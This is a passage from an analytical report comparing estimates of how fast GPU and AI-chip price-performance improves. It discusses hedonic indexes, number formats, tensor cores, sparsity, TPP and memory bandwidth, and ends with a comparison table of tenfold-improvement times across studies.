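Byrne and colleagues left out such features because an index that relies on clock speed can miss real progress. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because of heat, but Intel continued to improve performance in other ways. Sawyer and So's nine-variable model also has a weakness, since it estimates that a higher score on the single-task benchmark lowers a chip's price. That makes little sense, and the variables probably overlap too much for the model to separate their effects.

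A simpler check gives a result near the lower estimates. Adams and Sawyer report that the average score of Intel processors priced from $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, on a benchmark that counts all the cores. The score grew about 11.5% a year, which means the price of performance fell about 10% a year. The model that the Bureau adopted in 2018, which uses the same benchmark, gives a fall of 11% a year for 2009 to 2017. The official index clearly missed part of the fall, but the missing part was probably much smaller than the gap between 6% and 42%.

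Hedonic rates are not directly comparable with the GPU rates. A price per FLOP/s treats a chip with twice the speed as worth exactly twice as much, which is the same as setting β to 1. In the preferred hedonic model, β was about 2.6 for most of the later years, so 10% more performance was associated with a price about 28% higher. The same improvement in speed therefore produces a much larger fall in the quality-adjusted price. List prices of new Intel chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing price by performance, as GPU studies do, gives a fall of roughly 31% a year instead of the hedonic rate of 42%.

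The 42% annual fall in price per FLOP/s already includes the improvement in performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents this fall and the 29% rise in performance as separate trends that both increase performance per dollar. Combining them would count the performance gains twice and give a fall of 55% a year.

The market for AI models now shows the same pattern as Intel's list prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared list prices for the use of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. Matched-model methods gave a fall of about 7% a year, while a hedonic index gave about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the hedonic fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) put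 the quality-adjusted fall at about 70% a year and also found that it came from new models, not from price cuts on existing ones.

### When each kind of price misleads

Release prices show how much better value new products offer at launch. They misstate what buyers pay when shop prices move away from release prices, as happened in 2017 and again in 2026, when rental prices also rose. They also give the wrong trend for buyers if the gap between release and shop prices differs between the start and end of the data.

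Even a card's launch price can be uncertain. TechPowerUp lists the HD 5850 at $299 instead of $259, a 15% difference. In a nine-year series, an error of that size in the first price would change a tenfold time of 13.5 years by more than a year if the calculation used only the first and last prices.

Active prices are closer than release prices to what people pay, but only if people buy at those prices. A shop may keep listing an old card at a price that nobody accepts. This can badly distort an average or a matched-model index, but it does little harm to a series of lowest prices, because the overpriced card is never the cheapest. A series of lowest prices is more easily distorted by a falsely low price, since a single one can set the minimum.

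Forecasts based on active prices have a further problem, because a discount can't keep shrinking once it is gone. Suppose there was no discount left in January 2020, and that prices per FLOP/s continue to fall tenfold every 13.5 years for release prices and every 17 years for active prices. By 2037, the lowest active price would be 1.8 times the lowest release price. Shortages can cause markups that large, but the markup would have to keep growing for the two rates to stay different.

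## How the choice of calculation changes the rate

A GPU's speed is as ambiguous as its price, because a single chip has several peak speeds. This is why AI Impacts, using active prices from one website, got estimates ranging from 5 to 17 years for a tenfold fall in price per FLOP/s.

The table shows how large the differences are for Nvidia's H100. It divides a price of $34,000 by each peak speed on Nvidia's specification page.

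| Calculation on the H100 | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Price per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | $507 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | $69 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | $34 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | $17 |
| FP8, tensor cores, with sparsity | 3,958 | $8.60 |

The top and bottom prices differ by a factor of 59. A study that used FP32 speeds for old chips and the highest listed speed for new ones would count that factor as progress over time.

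### Why one chip has several speeds

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gives the area of a multiplier in one older manufacturing process as 7,700 square micrometres for FP32, 1,640 for FP16 and 282 for 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). Shorter numbers also take up less memory. In practice, halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second in FP16, 624 trillion in INT8 and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit whole numbers, according to slides from a talk to the computing society ACM. (Operations on whole numbers are not strictly FLOP, but chip makers list them side by side.)

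Tensor cores make a bigger difference than shorter numbers alone. A tensor core multiplies small grids of numbers with a single instruction, while an ordinary core handles numbers one at a time. Nvidia's first version, from 2017, could multiply two 4-by-4 grids of FP16 numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-adds. This saves energy because the chip has fewer instructions to fetch and decode. By Dally's figures, that overhead uses 30 picojoules per instruction, 20 times the energy of a single FP16 multiply-add. A tensor-core instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead.

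Chipmakers count each multiply-add as two operations, as in the calculation of the K40m's peak speed. This doubles every chip's stated speed, so it doesn't affect the yearly rate. However, programs that can't pair multiplications with additions reach at most half the stated peak.

Using figures that assume sparsity is harder to justify. Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half the work when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Ordinary data rarely fits this pattern, so developers have to prepare a model for it. Nvidia's H100 page lists FP16 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a university computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as high without it.

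Sparsity doesn't always double a chip's FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its 2025 chip, Blackwell Ultra, at 15,000 trillion FLOP/s in its 4-bit format without sparsity and 20,000 trillion with it, a gain of a third.

Including sparsity makes the trend steeper because older chips don't support it. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, including it raises the yearly growth in FP16 speed from 62% to 73%.

### A gain that happens once

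Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared each chip's speed in newer number formats with the same chip's FP32 speed, so the chip's age and price had no effect on the result. On average, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8. On the H100, they were about 7, 15 and 30 times as fast.

The averages are rough because Epoch AI had tensor-core speeds for only seven chips in TF32, eight in FP16 and ten in INT8. It also left out chips that ran no faster in the shorter format, so the averages describe chips with circuits built for these formats.

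Epoch AI found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. At that rate, the eightfold gain (three doublings) from switching to tensor cores in FP16 would have taken about seven years.

Suppose performance per dollar in a fixed format doubles every 2.5 years, and AI developers switch once during a decade from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores. Over that decade, ordinary progress multiplies performance per dollar by 16 and the switch multiplies it by 8, for a total of 128, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase every 4.7 years. In the next decade, without another switch, a tenfold increase takes 8.3 years again. A forecaster who extended the first decade's trend would predict a 128-fold gain instead of a 16-fold gain, an overestimate by a factor of 8.

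A 16-bit number format can be halved only four times before it reaches a single bit. Nvidia has already taken two of those steps, to FP8 and FP4. If each halving doubles the speed, the remaining two can increase it at most fourfold.

Accuracy will probably become the limit sooner. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Dally shows that rounding to the nearest 4-bit whole number can cause an error of 33%. Other ways of using the four bits cut the worst error to 13% or 9%. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. This is why Nvidia reports that the format needs about 1.8 times less memory than FP8 instead of 2 times less. It also reports that accuracy is often within 1% of FP8 when running a trained model.

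Experts disagree about how much more improvement is possible. Dally expects further gains from simpler number formats and more sparsity, according to Merritt's article *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will continue, because shorter numbers and joining several chips into one GPU are short-term solutions that may soon bring smaller returns. The limit on how few bits a number can use supports their view on number formats, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of improvement.

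### Moving chip area from one format to another

A chip has limited space, so circuits for one format leave less room for another. Three people, including an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts about this constraint. AI Impacts' 2020 study suggested that FP16 prices had fallen faster than FP32 prices partly because FP16 was "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip.

The numbers fit this explanation. Release-price trends show annual falls of 26% for FP16 and 17% for FP32, which would make FP16 about 1.8 times cheaper relative to FP32 over the five years and four months of FP16 data. Earlier Nvidia chips had no FP16 circuits and ran FP16 calculations at FP32 speed. Chips with the circuits can run them twice as fast, which would more than account for the difference. But AI Impacts didn't test this explanation, and its FP32 rate comes from a longer period.

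Nvidia moved chip area between formats again in 2025. Its B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, does up to 50% more FP4 work than the B200 but less INT8 and FP64 work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. FP64 is the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations need. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's best chip of 2025 does about 63 times as much FP64 work per second as Nvidia's best. A physicist and an AI company could therefore disagree about whether the same new Nvidia chip had made computing cheaper.

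The number format also changes which card is the best value. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most FP32 performance per dollar, but with 4-bit whole numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. A running minimum for FP32 would be based on the Radeon and leave out the RTX 4090, which was far cheaper for low-precision AI work.

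### Should ordinary and tensor cores share one trend?

When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database in 2024, it estimated that the raw number of operations per second was growing by around 20% a year, and it described tensor cores and reduced precision as improvements on top of that trend.

Del Sozzo and colleagues combine ordinary and tensor cores in one series for each number format. For FP16, they use FP32 speeds until 2016, then ordinary FP16 cores, and tensor cores from 2017. For FP32, they switch to tensor cores in 2020. They combine the two kinds of core because both compete for the same space on a chip, so tracking only one kind would miss cases where a chip loses ordinary cores but gains tensor cores.

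Nvidia's C870 from 2007 did 0.35 trillion FLOP/s. Fifteen years later, the H100 did 67 trillion on its ordinary FP32 cores, which is growth of 42% a year. Counting the H100's tensor cores instead raises the growth to 62% a year in TF32 and 70% in FP16.

In the full data, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed grew 62% a year in FP16 and 51% in FP32, compared with the 36% and 28% they quote from Epoch AI. Pooling is only part of the reason, because the datasets also differ. Epoch AI's covered about 170 devices of many kinds, while Del Sozzo and colleagues used 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs. They don't report how much each difference contributes. The two sources nearly agree on FP32 speed per dollar, with growth rates of 31% and 30% a year. Speed grew faster for Nvidia's datacenter chips, but their launch prices also rose by about 15% a year.

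The pooled FP32 series includes TF32, which Del Sozzo and colleagues treat as FP32 for simplicity. TF32 numbers have only 19 bits rather than 32, so part of the measured growth comes from using shorter numbers.

Pooling better measures what AI developers gained in the past, because they did move their work to tensor cores, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. A line fitted through a one-time jump spreads the jump over all the years, and extending the line assumes more jumps at the same pace. A forecaster would do better to start from the trend within one format and add any expected switches to other formats separately.

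### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the performance of AI chips grows much faster than doubling every two years, but it has no fixed rate. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes a 2020 newspaper column in which the chips "more than double in performance every two years", which means growth of more than 41% a year. Nvidia's charts show far higher rates.

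Dally's chart begins with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second in FP32. It ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion in an 8-bit format with sparsity. Dally splits this gain of about 1,000 times into four parts:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

Better manufacturing, the traditional source of progress, contributed only about 10% a year over the decade. Without number formats and sparsity, the gain is about 31 times, or 41% a year. This split is debatable because going from 32 bits to 8 halves the number of bits twice, which would usually make a chip 4 times as fast, not 16. If number formats account for a factor of 4, the remaining gain is 125 times, or 62% a year.

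A version that Huang presented in 2024 is even steeper. It goes from the 2016 P100, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, to the 2024 B200, at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year. They object that the law is based on the peak speeds of five chips or chip designs, that it mixes number formats of different lengths, and that these formats can't keep getting shorter.

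Huang's law also leaves out price. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest chip rose about 23% a year from 2007 to 2025. With prices rising at that rate, 138% annual growth in speed per chip would be about 94% annual growth in speed per dollar.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure that allows for the length of the numbers. The US government uses it to decide which AI chips need a licence for export. It is the peak speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits:

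TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip's score is its TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits, the H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (990 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), so the extra speed from halving the bits no longer counts as progress. US export rules use a chip's highest score. The strictest controls can apply from 4,800, and the A100 is just above that at 4,992.

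Measuring in TPP removes much of the growth from the 2024 version of Huang's law. The P100 scores 19 × 16, or 304. The B200 does 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 without sparsity, so it scores 10,000 × 4, or 40,000. The gain is about 130 times in eight years, or 84% a year instead of 138%. The rate is still high partly because the comparison starts with the P100, the last flagship before tensor cores, and TPP does not adjust for those.

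TPP also doesn't correct for designers giving more of the chip's area to one number format. The version of the B300 that Del Sozzo and colleagues used has a TPP of 56,000 in FP4 but only 36,000 in FP8. Using the FP4 score, they find that the B300 offers 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the older H200. For a developer who needs 16-bit numbers (FP16), the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200, but only about 1.65 times as fast per dollar because it has a higher price.

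### Memory got cheaper much more slowly

These measures all describe arithmetic, but a chip also has to move numbers between its memory and its cores, at a speed called memory bandwidth. On Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, compared with 41% for FP16 FLOP/s per dollar. At 7.8% a year, a tenfold gain takes 31 years. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would shorten that to about 23 years, still more than three times as long as for FP16 arithmetic. The data are scattered, so the exact rate is uncertain, but this uncertainty is small compared with the gap.

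Epoch AI found the same kind of gap in a different set of chips, where memory bandwidth doubled about every 4 years and FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years.

Each number read from memory therefore has to be used more often to keep the chip busy. The P100 could do about 29 FP16 operations for every byte it read from memory, while the H100 can do 295. Training a model usually reuses numbers many times, so it can benefit from much of the extra arithmetic. A chatbot answering one user at a time benefits much less, because it reads most of the model for every word or part of a word and uses each number for about one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit numbers, that is about one operation per byte, which limits the H100 to about 0.3% of its peak speed. Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each number for all of them.

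Because NVFP4 numbers are shorter than FP16 numbers, a chip can also read about 3.5 times as many of them in the same time, so bandwidth in bytes understates the gain for a developer who switches. Each new format gives that gain only once.

A price per FLOP/s can miss a change in memory, as it does with Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin. Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 trillion bytes per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), also describes a reduction. The headline FP4 speed stayed at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity. If the chip's price also stayed the same, its price per FLOP/s would not change, but a workload that depends entirely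 on memory bandwidth would cost about 15% more.

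## What release prices show from 2006 to 2025

Estimates of how long the release price per FP32 FLOP/s takes to fall tenfold range from 5 to 12.5 years. They differ mostly because the studies include different chips and fit their trend lines differently.

### Three rates from one dataset

In a study Epoch AI published in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu got three different rates from a single dataset. They built the dataset by merging a list of 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs from the Median Group, a research group, with a list of 413 GPUs collected by Sun and colleagues. They removed duplicates and counted near-identical versions of a product, such as Nvidia's K40c and K40d, as one GPU.

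They also dropped GPUs from before 2006. Those cards predate general-purpose computing on GPUs, and their speeds couldn't be confirmed because most of the data sheets gave no figure in FLOP/s. Points at the start of a series strongly affect the slope of a fitted line, so a few wrong speeds there could have changed the result noticeably. The final dataset had 470 GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021.

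Across all 470 GPUs, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means it increased tenfold every 8.2 years. For 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years (tenfold every 6.9 years). For 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in a given month, it doubled every 2.95 years (tenfold every 9.8 years).

Seventy-five papers on milestone AI models used 42 different GPU models, but only 26 of those were in the dataset, so the estimate based on them is rough. Its 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years includes the 2.46 years estimated for all GPUs.

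If the faster rate is real, it may reflect changes in which GPUs researchers chose more than improvements in the chips. The older GPUs in this group offered average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. If researchers moved over ten years from average cards to cards with 70% more FLOP/s per dollar than average, that alone would shorten a doubling time of 2.46 years to about 2.07. Researchers did benefit from switching to better-value cards, but they can't keep gaining this way once they already buy the best ones.

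The slower rate for the best-value GPUs means the average GPU was catching up. At the fitted rates, speed per dollar grew about 68-fold in 15 years for the average GPU and about 34-fold for the best ones, so the gap between them halved. The paper reports that the difference in rates is statistically significant but doesn't explain it. The difference can't last forever, because the average GPU would eventually offer better value than the best one.

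Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years. They thought 2 years was too aggressive because changes in what AI labs bought could explain part of the result for the 26 GPUs, and they considered anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible. Their choice is reasonable for GPUs as a whole, but someone who always bought the card with the most FP32 speed per dollar would have seen progress closer to the 2.95-year rate.

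The analysis left out many GPUs because it had no prices for them. A check of 1,848 GPUs with known speeds, with or without prices, found almost the same growth in speed, though the GPUs with prices tended to be faster. The similar growth is reassuring about speeds, but the check can't show whether the missing prices followed a different trend.

### The disagreement with AI Impacts

The 2022 study describes its trend as considerably faster than earlier work on GPU price-performance had generally found. But it lists only two earlier GPU studies, and one of them, by the Median Group, found an even faster trend. The claim therefore depends on the other study, by AI Impacts, which the 2022 study cites as finding that FP32 price-performance took 14.7 years to improve tenfold.

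The study cites 14.7 years from AI Impacts, which reported 12.5 years for release prices and 17 years for active prices. The 14.7 may come from averaging those two results, which gives 14.75, but averaging does not explain the other two citations. For FP16, the study cites 10 years, which is AI Impacts' active-price result. For fused multiply-adds in FP16, it cites 6.1 years, which is longer than AI Impacts' result for either release prices (4 years) or active prices (4.5 years).

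A fairer comparison uses release prices and the best-value GPUs in both studies. On that basis, the price per FLOP/s falls tenfold in 12.5 years in AI Impacts' data and in 9.8 years in Epoch AI's. The end dates probably explain some of the remaining gap. AI Impacts' series stops in January 2020, after more than two years without a new lowest price, while Epoch AI's continues into 2021.

The two studies nearly agree for FP16. Epoch AI found from 91 GPUs that the price per FLOP/s fell tenfold every 7.6 years. AI Impacts found that release prices fell 26% a year, which also gives a tenfold fall every 7.6 years. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's interval is wide, from 5.6 to 12 years.

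The main dispute is about fused multiply-adds, for which AI Impacts found that the price per FLOP/s fell tenfold in about 4 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu objected that this trend is based on nine data points. A running minimum can reduce a large dataset to a few points, and nine is especially few when some of them come from the one-time switch to tensor cores.

The 2022 study's FP16 result doesn't refute the 4-year estimate, because AI Impacts tracked fused multiply-adds to capture what tensor cores could do, and the 2022 study doesn't mention tensor cores. The 4-year estimate may describe the fall in prices between 2014 and 2020 quite well, but it is a poor guide to the years after, when buyers already had tensor cores.

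In 2018, the Median Group estimated that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or rose tenfold in 5 years. Its fit gave more weight to GPUs with more speed per dollar. Those are mostly newer GPUs, so the slope depended heavily on the last few years of data. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also found problems in the group's estimates, which the group then corrected. Epoch AI's table lists the 1.5-year figure but doesn't indicate whether it predates the correction. Epoch AI started from the same 223 GPUs, added more, and found that a tenfold gain took 8.2 years, so the 5-year estimate deserves little weight.

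### Only chips that people use for AI

A year later, Epoch AI built a separate dataset of 47 chips used in notable AI experiments since 2010, this time including Google's TPUs. For the 33 chips with known prices, FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. At that rate it improves tenfold in 7 years, almost the same as for the 26 GPUs in the 2022 study. As with those GPUs, the trend may simply reflect researchers becoming better at choosing chips.

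Google rented out its TPUs instead of selling them, so they had no release price. Epoch AI estimated one from Google Cloud's rental prices on 3 July 2023. It assumed that 40% of the rental price was profit and that a chip's purchase price was spread over two years of use.

The two-year assumption can distort the trend when some prices come from sales and others from rentals, though it has no effect if it applies equally to every chip. For example, a chip that costs $17,520 costs $1 an hour over two years. If a cloud provider spreads that cost over four years, it needs to charge only 50 cents an hour before profit, and Epoch AI's method would give a purchase price of $8,760.

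Using rental prices from a single day can cause another error. The data lists old TPUs at their 2023 rental prices, which may be well below what Google charged when the chips were new. That would make old chips look like better value than they were at launch and slow the measured trend. Epoch AI doesn't report how many of the 33 prices came from Google Cloud, so the size of either error is unknown.

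AI chips offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs throughout the period. The Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card cost about $15 per trillion FLOP/s (converted from Epoch AI's two-year figure), compared with $507 for the H100 at its release price. AI companies still bought the H100 for its tensor cores and fast connections to other chips, which FP32 speed doesn't measure. These can make it a better choice than a gaming card for a cluster of thousands of chips.

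Later datasets define AI chips differently. Our World in Data includes a GPU only if someone trained a model with over a billion parameters on it, or if its maker designed it for machine learning. Epoch AI's current database of over 180 chips also includes chips that major cloud companies rent out for AI work. Under any of these rules, a gaming card is included only after AI developers have chosen it, so changes in their choices can affect the trend.

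### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoided this problem by including every datacenter GPU that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025, whether or not anyone used it for AI. They argue that Epoch AI's broader samples give too much weight to chips that few people use. They found prices for 68 of the 102 GPUs on their list.

Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in FP16 and 31% a year in FP32. At those rates, it increases tenfold in 6.7 years and 8.5 years, respectively. The rates include tensor cores and are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would shorten the times to about 6.3 and 7.8 years.

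Release prices of datacenter GPUs rose 15% a year, doubling every five years. Prices in the data range from $1,300 to $55,000. The 15% is a rough average, because Nvidia sells cheap and expensive datacenter GPUs at the same time, and the release date explains only about half of the variation in price.

The trend is much clearer for the fastest GPU of each year, whatever its price. Release prices rose 23% a year across these 18 chips, and the release date explains 97% of the variation. Their FP16 speed grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for the whole range, but the higher prices more than cancelled out this advantage. Speed per dollar grew about 37.5% a year for the fastest chips, which means it took 7.2 years to increase tenfold, compared with 6.7 years for the whole range.

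Restricting the sample to one company's datacenter GPUs does not fully solve the weighting problem that Del Sozzo and colleagues raise. Each model with a price still counts once, however many Nvidia sold, so the H100, on which companies spent tens of billions of dollars, has no more influence on the trend line than an obscure card from 2012. Their list also includes six versions of the K40, although some may have dropped out of the per-dollar analysis for lack of a price. In 2022, Epoch AI merged such versions into one GPU.

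### Similar rates from very different chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with the 30% yearly growth in performance per dollar that Rahman reported and with the 24% yearly fall in price per trillion FLOP/s that Baily and colleagues found. A tenfold improvement takes nearly the same time in all three: 8.5 years for Del Sozzo and colleagues in FP32, 8.8 for Rahman and 8.4 for Baily and colleagues.

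Speed and price changed at very different rates in these samples. In FP32, Nvidia's datacenter GPUs became 51% faster and 15% more expensive a year. Baily and colleagues used TechPowerUp's list, which includes laptop, desktop and workstation GPUs, and found that speed rose 23% a year while prices fell 1%. In Epoch AI's sample of 470 GPUs, speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar doubled only slightly more slowly, so prices rose about 2% a year.

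One likely reason is that gamers have limited budgets, so makers of gaming cards aim each new model at roughly the same price, while companies that fill datacenters will pay far more for a faster chip. Epoch AI's latest overview, from November 2026, is consistent with this explanation. AI performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, while performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If both rates held since 2015, the price per chip rose about 21% a year, close to the 23% for Nvidia's fastest chips.

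The FP32 estimates still agree less than they appear to, because Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores and Baily and colleagues don't. Without tensor cores, FP32 speed grew 42% a year from Nvidia's C870 in 2007 to the H100 in 2022. If prices rose 23% a year over that time, speed per dollar grew only about 16% a year, and a tenfold gain took about 16 years. This is a rough estimate from two chips, but it suggests that, without counting tensor cores, datacenter GPUs improved much more slowly per dollar than the consumer cards.

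The 24% yearly fall is also puzzling, because a 23% rise in speed and a 1% fall in price would lower the price per FLOP/s by only 20%. Baily and colleagues may have averaged the yearly changes separately, in which case the numbers need not match. Or the figures may be changes in logarithms, which add up to 24. The price per FLOP/s would then fall by 21% a year in ordinary percentages, and a tenfold fall would take 9.6 years instead of 8.4.

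Rahman's 30% is also a rough match. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare it with both their FP16 and FP32 results, but it agrees with only one and is 11 percentage points below the other.

### From the P100 to the GB300

The GB300, a Blackwell Ultra datacenter GPU from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI. It costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Epoch AI measures performance in TPP, which accounts for the bit length of each operation, so the switch to shorter number formats does not inflate the result.

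A 37-fold gain in nine years works out to 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.7 years. Epoch AI's figure for chips bought from 2023 to 2025 is also 49%, but the match is a coincidence, since the two figures cover different periods and chips.

Starting the comparison with the P100 makes recent progress look faster, because the P100 was the last flagship without tensor cores. The A100, released in 2020, is a better starting point for judging recent progress. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offered about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar in 2025 as the A100 did in early 2023. Spread over the five years between their releases, that gain implies a tenfold increase every 8.8 years, or about every 8 years if the A100's price is also adjusted for inflation since 2020. The large gain since the P100 is therefore a poor guide to how fast the next tenfold gain will come.

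### How researchers estimate a datacenter GPU's price

Most datacenter chips have no list price, so Epoch AI uses reported deals, statements by executives and the value of large orders to estimate what buyers paid. If it finds only a range, it takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest prices. A range of $30,000 to $40,000 would give an estimate of about $34,600.

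Price estimates for the same chip can differ a lot. Epoch AI's hardware database gives the H100 a release price of $34,000, but its study of chip sales uses $30,000 for 2023. The gap is larger for Blackwell Ultra. The inflation-adjusted 5.5-fold increase over the P100's $5,700 implies a price of about $42,000 for the GB300 in 2025 dollars. The highest price in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is $55,000, apparently for the B300, another version of the same design. They approximated it from the price of a system with several GPUs. At $55,000, the gain since the P100 would be about 28-fold instead of 37-fold, and the time for a tenfold gain would be 6.2 years instead of 5.7.

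Epoch AI prices Google's TPUs, which Google designs for its own use, at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. This leaves out the profit that Google would want from an outside buyer, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. A TPU therefore looks cheaper next to an Nvidia GPU than it would if both were for sale on the same terms.

Missing prices can also change which chips enter a study. Del Sozzo and colleagues looked for the fastest GPU of each year that had a published price. For 2023, they used the NVL version of the H100. They replaced it with the SXM version when they compared Nvidia with its competitors, because they no longer needed prices.

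Errors of this size matter less in a long series. If buyers paid the full estimated price in 2007 but got a 20% discount by 2025, correcting for this would shorten the FP16 tenfold time from 6.7 years to about 6.5. The discount would have to be much larger, or the series much shorter, to change the result much. Random errors also partly cancel out across 68 GPUs, but not in a comparison of two chips.

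### Comparing the tenfold times

Five of the estimates below lie between 8.2 and 8.8 years. They are not fully independent, because three come from Epoch AI and the other two share some of their sources. Del Sozzo and colleagues took prices from TechPowerUp and Epoch AI, among others, and Baily and colleagues relied on TechPowerUp. Still, 8 to 9 years is the best-supported range for FP32 release prices. For AI work in FP16, the estimates are closer to 7 years, partly because they include gains from tensor cores.

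The table leaves out the figure of 49% a year on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard because that figure weights chips by buyers' spending and covers only three years. Brackets show 95% intervals for the 2022 study and a 90% interval for the 2023 study.

| Source | Chips | Calculation | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPU per FLOP/s in each ten-day period, 2007–2020 | FP32 | 12.5 |
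| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 9.8 (8.5–11.7) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading AI chips | Not specified | 8.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, with tensor cores | 8.5 |
| Baily and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes | FP32 | 8.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chip generations since the early 2010s | Not specified | 8.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 8.2 (7.5–9.0) |
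| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs with FP16 speeds | FP16 | 7.6 (5.6–12.0) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 18 fastest Nvidia datacenter GPUs, one per year | FP16, with tensor cores | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, some with cloud prices | FP32 | 7 (5–9) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs common in AI research | FP32 | 6.9 (5.1–10.4) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with tensor cores | 6.7 |
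| Epoch AI, 2026 | P100 and GB300 only | Speed × bits | 5.7 |
| Median Group, 2018 | 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs | FP32 | 5.0 |

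## The average over chips bought and chips in use

In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300 and $1.6 billion on Google's TPU v6e, yet a trend line through a list of releases would give the two chips equal weight. Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids this problem. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid:

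performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Each *i* is one of 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. TPP is total processing performance, which is peak speed times bits per number. The formula averages performance per dollar across all the models, weighting each by its share of spending. This average grew 49% a year.

Chip makers rarely publish sales for each model, so the unit numbers are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's reported revenue, splits it among models using executives' comments, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon disclosed a month later that it had 1.4 million. The spending in the 2026 series matches the lower number.

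The estimate of spending on Nvidia's chips comes from reported revenue, so a wrong price changes the estimated number of chips but not the estimated spending. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million, excluding China. If the whole gap exists because the model's prices are too high, Blackwell chips offered 18% more performance per dollar than the series shows. The gap could also come from how Epoch AI splits revenue between chip generations, or from sales of cheaper Blackwell versions.

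### Recomputing two quarters

The table shows the first and last quarters of the series. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, Q1 2023 | Spending, Q1 2023 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 | Spending, Q4 2025 |
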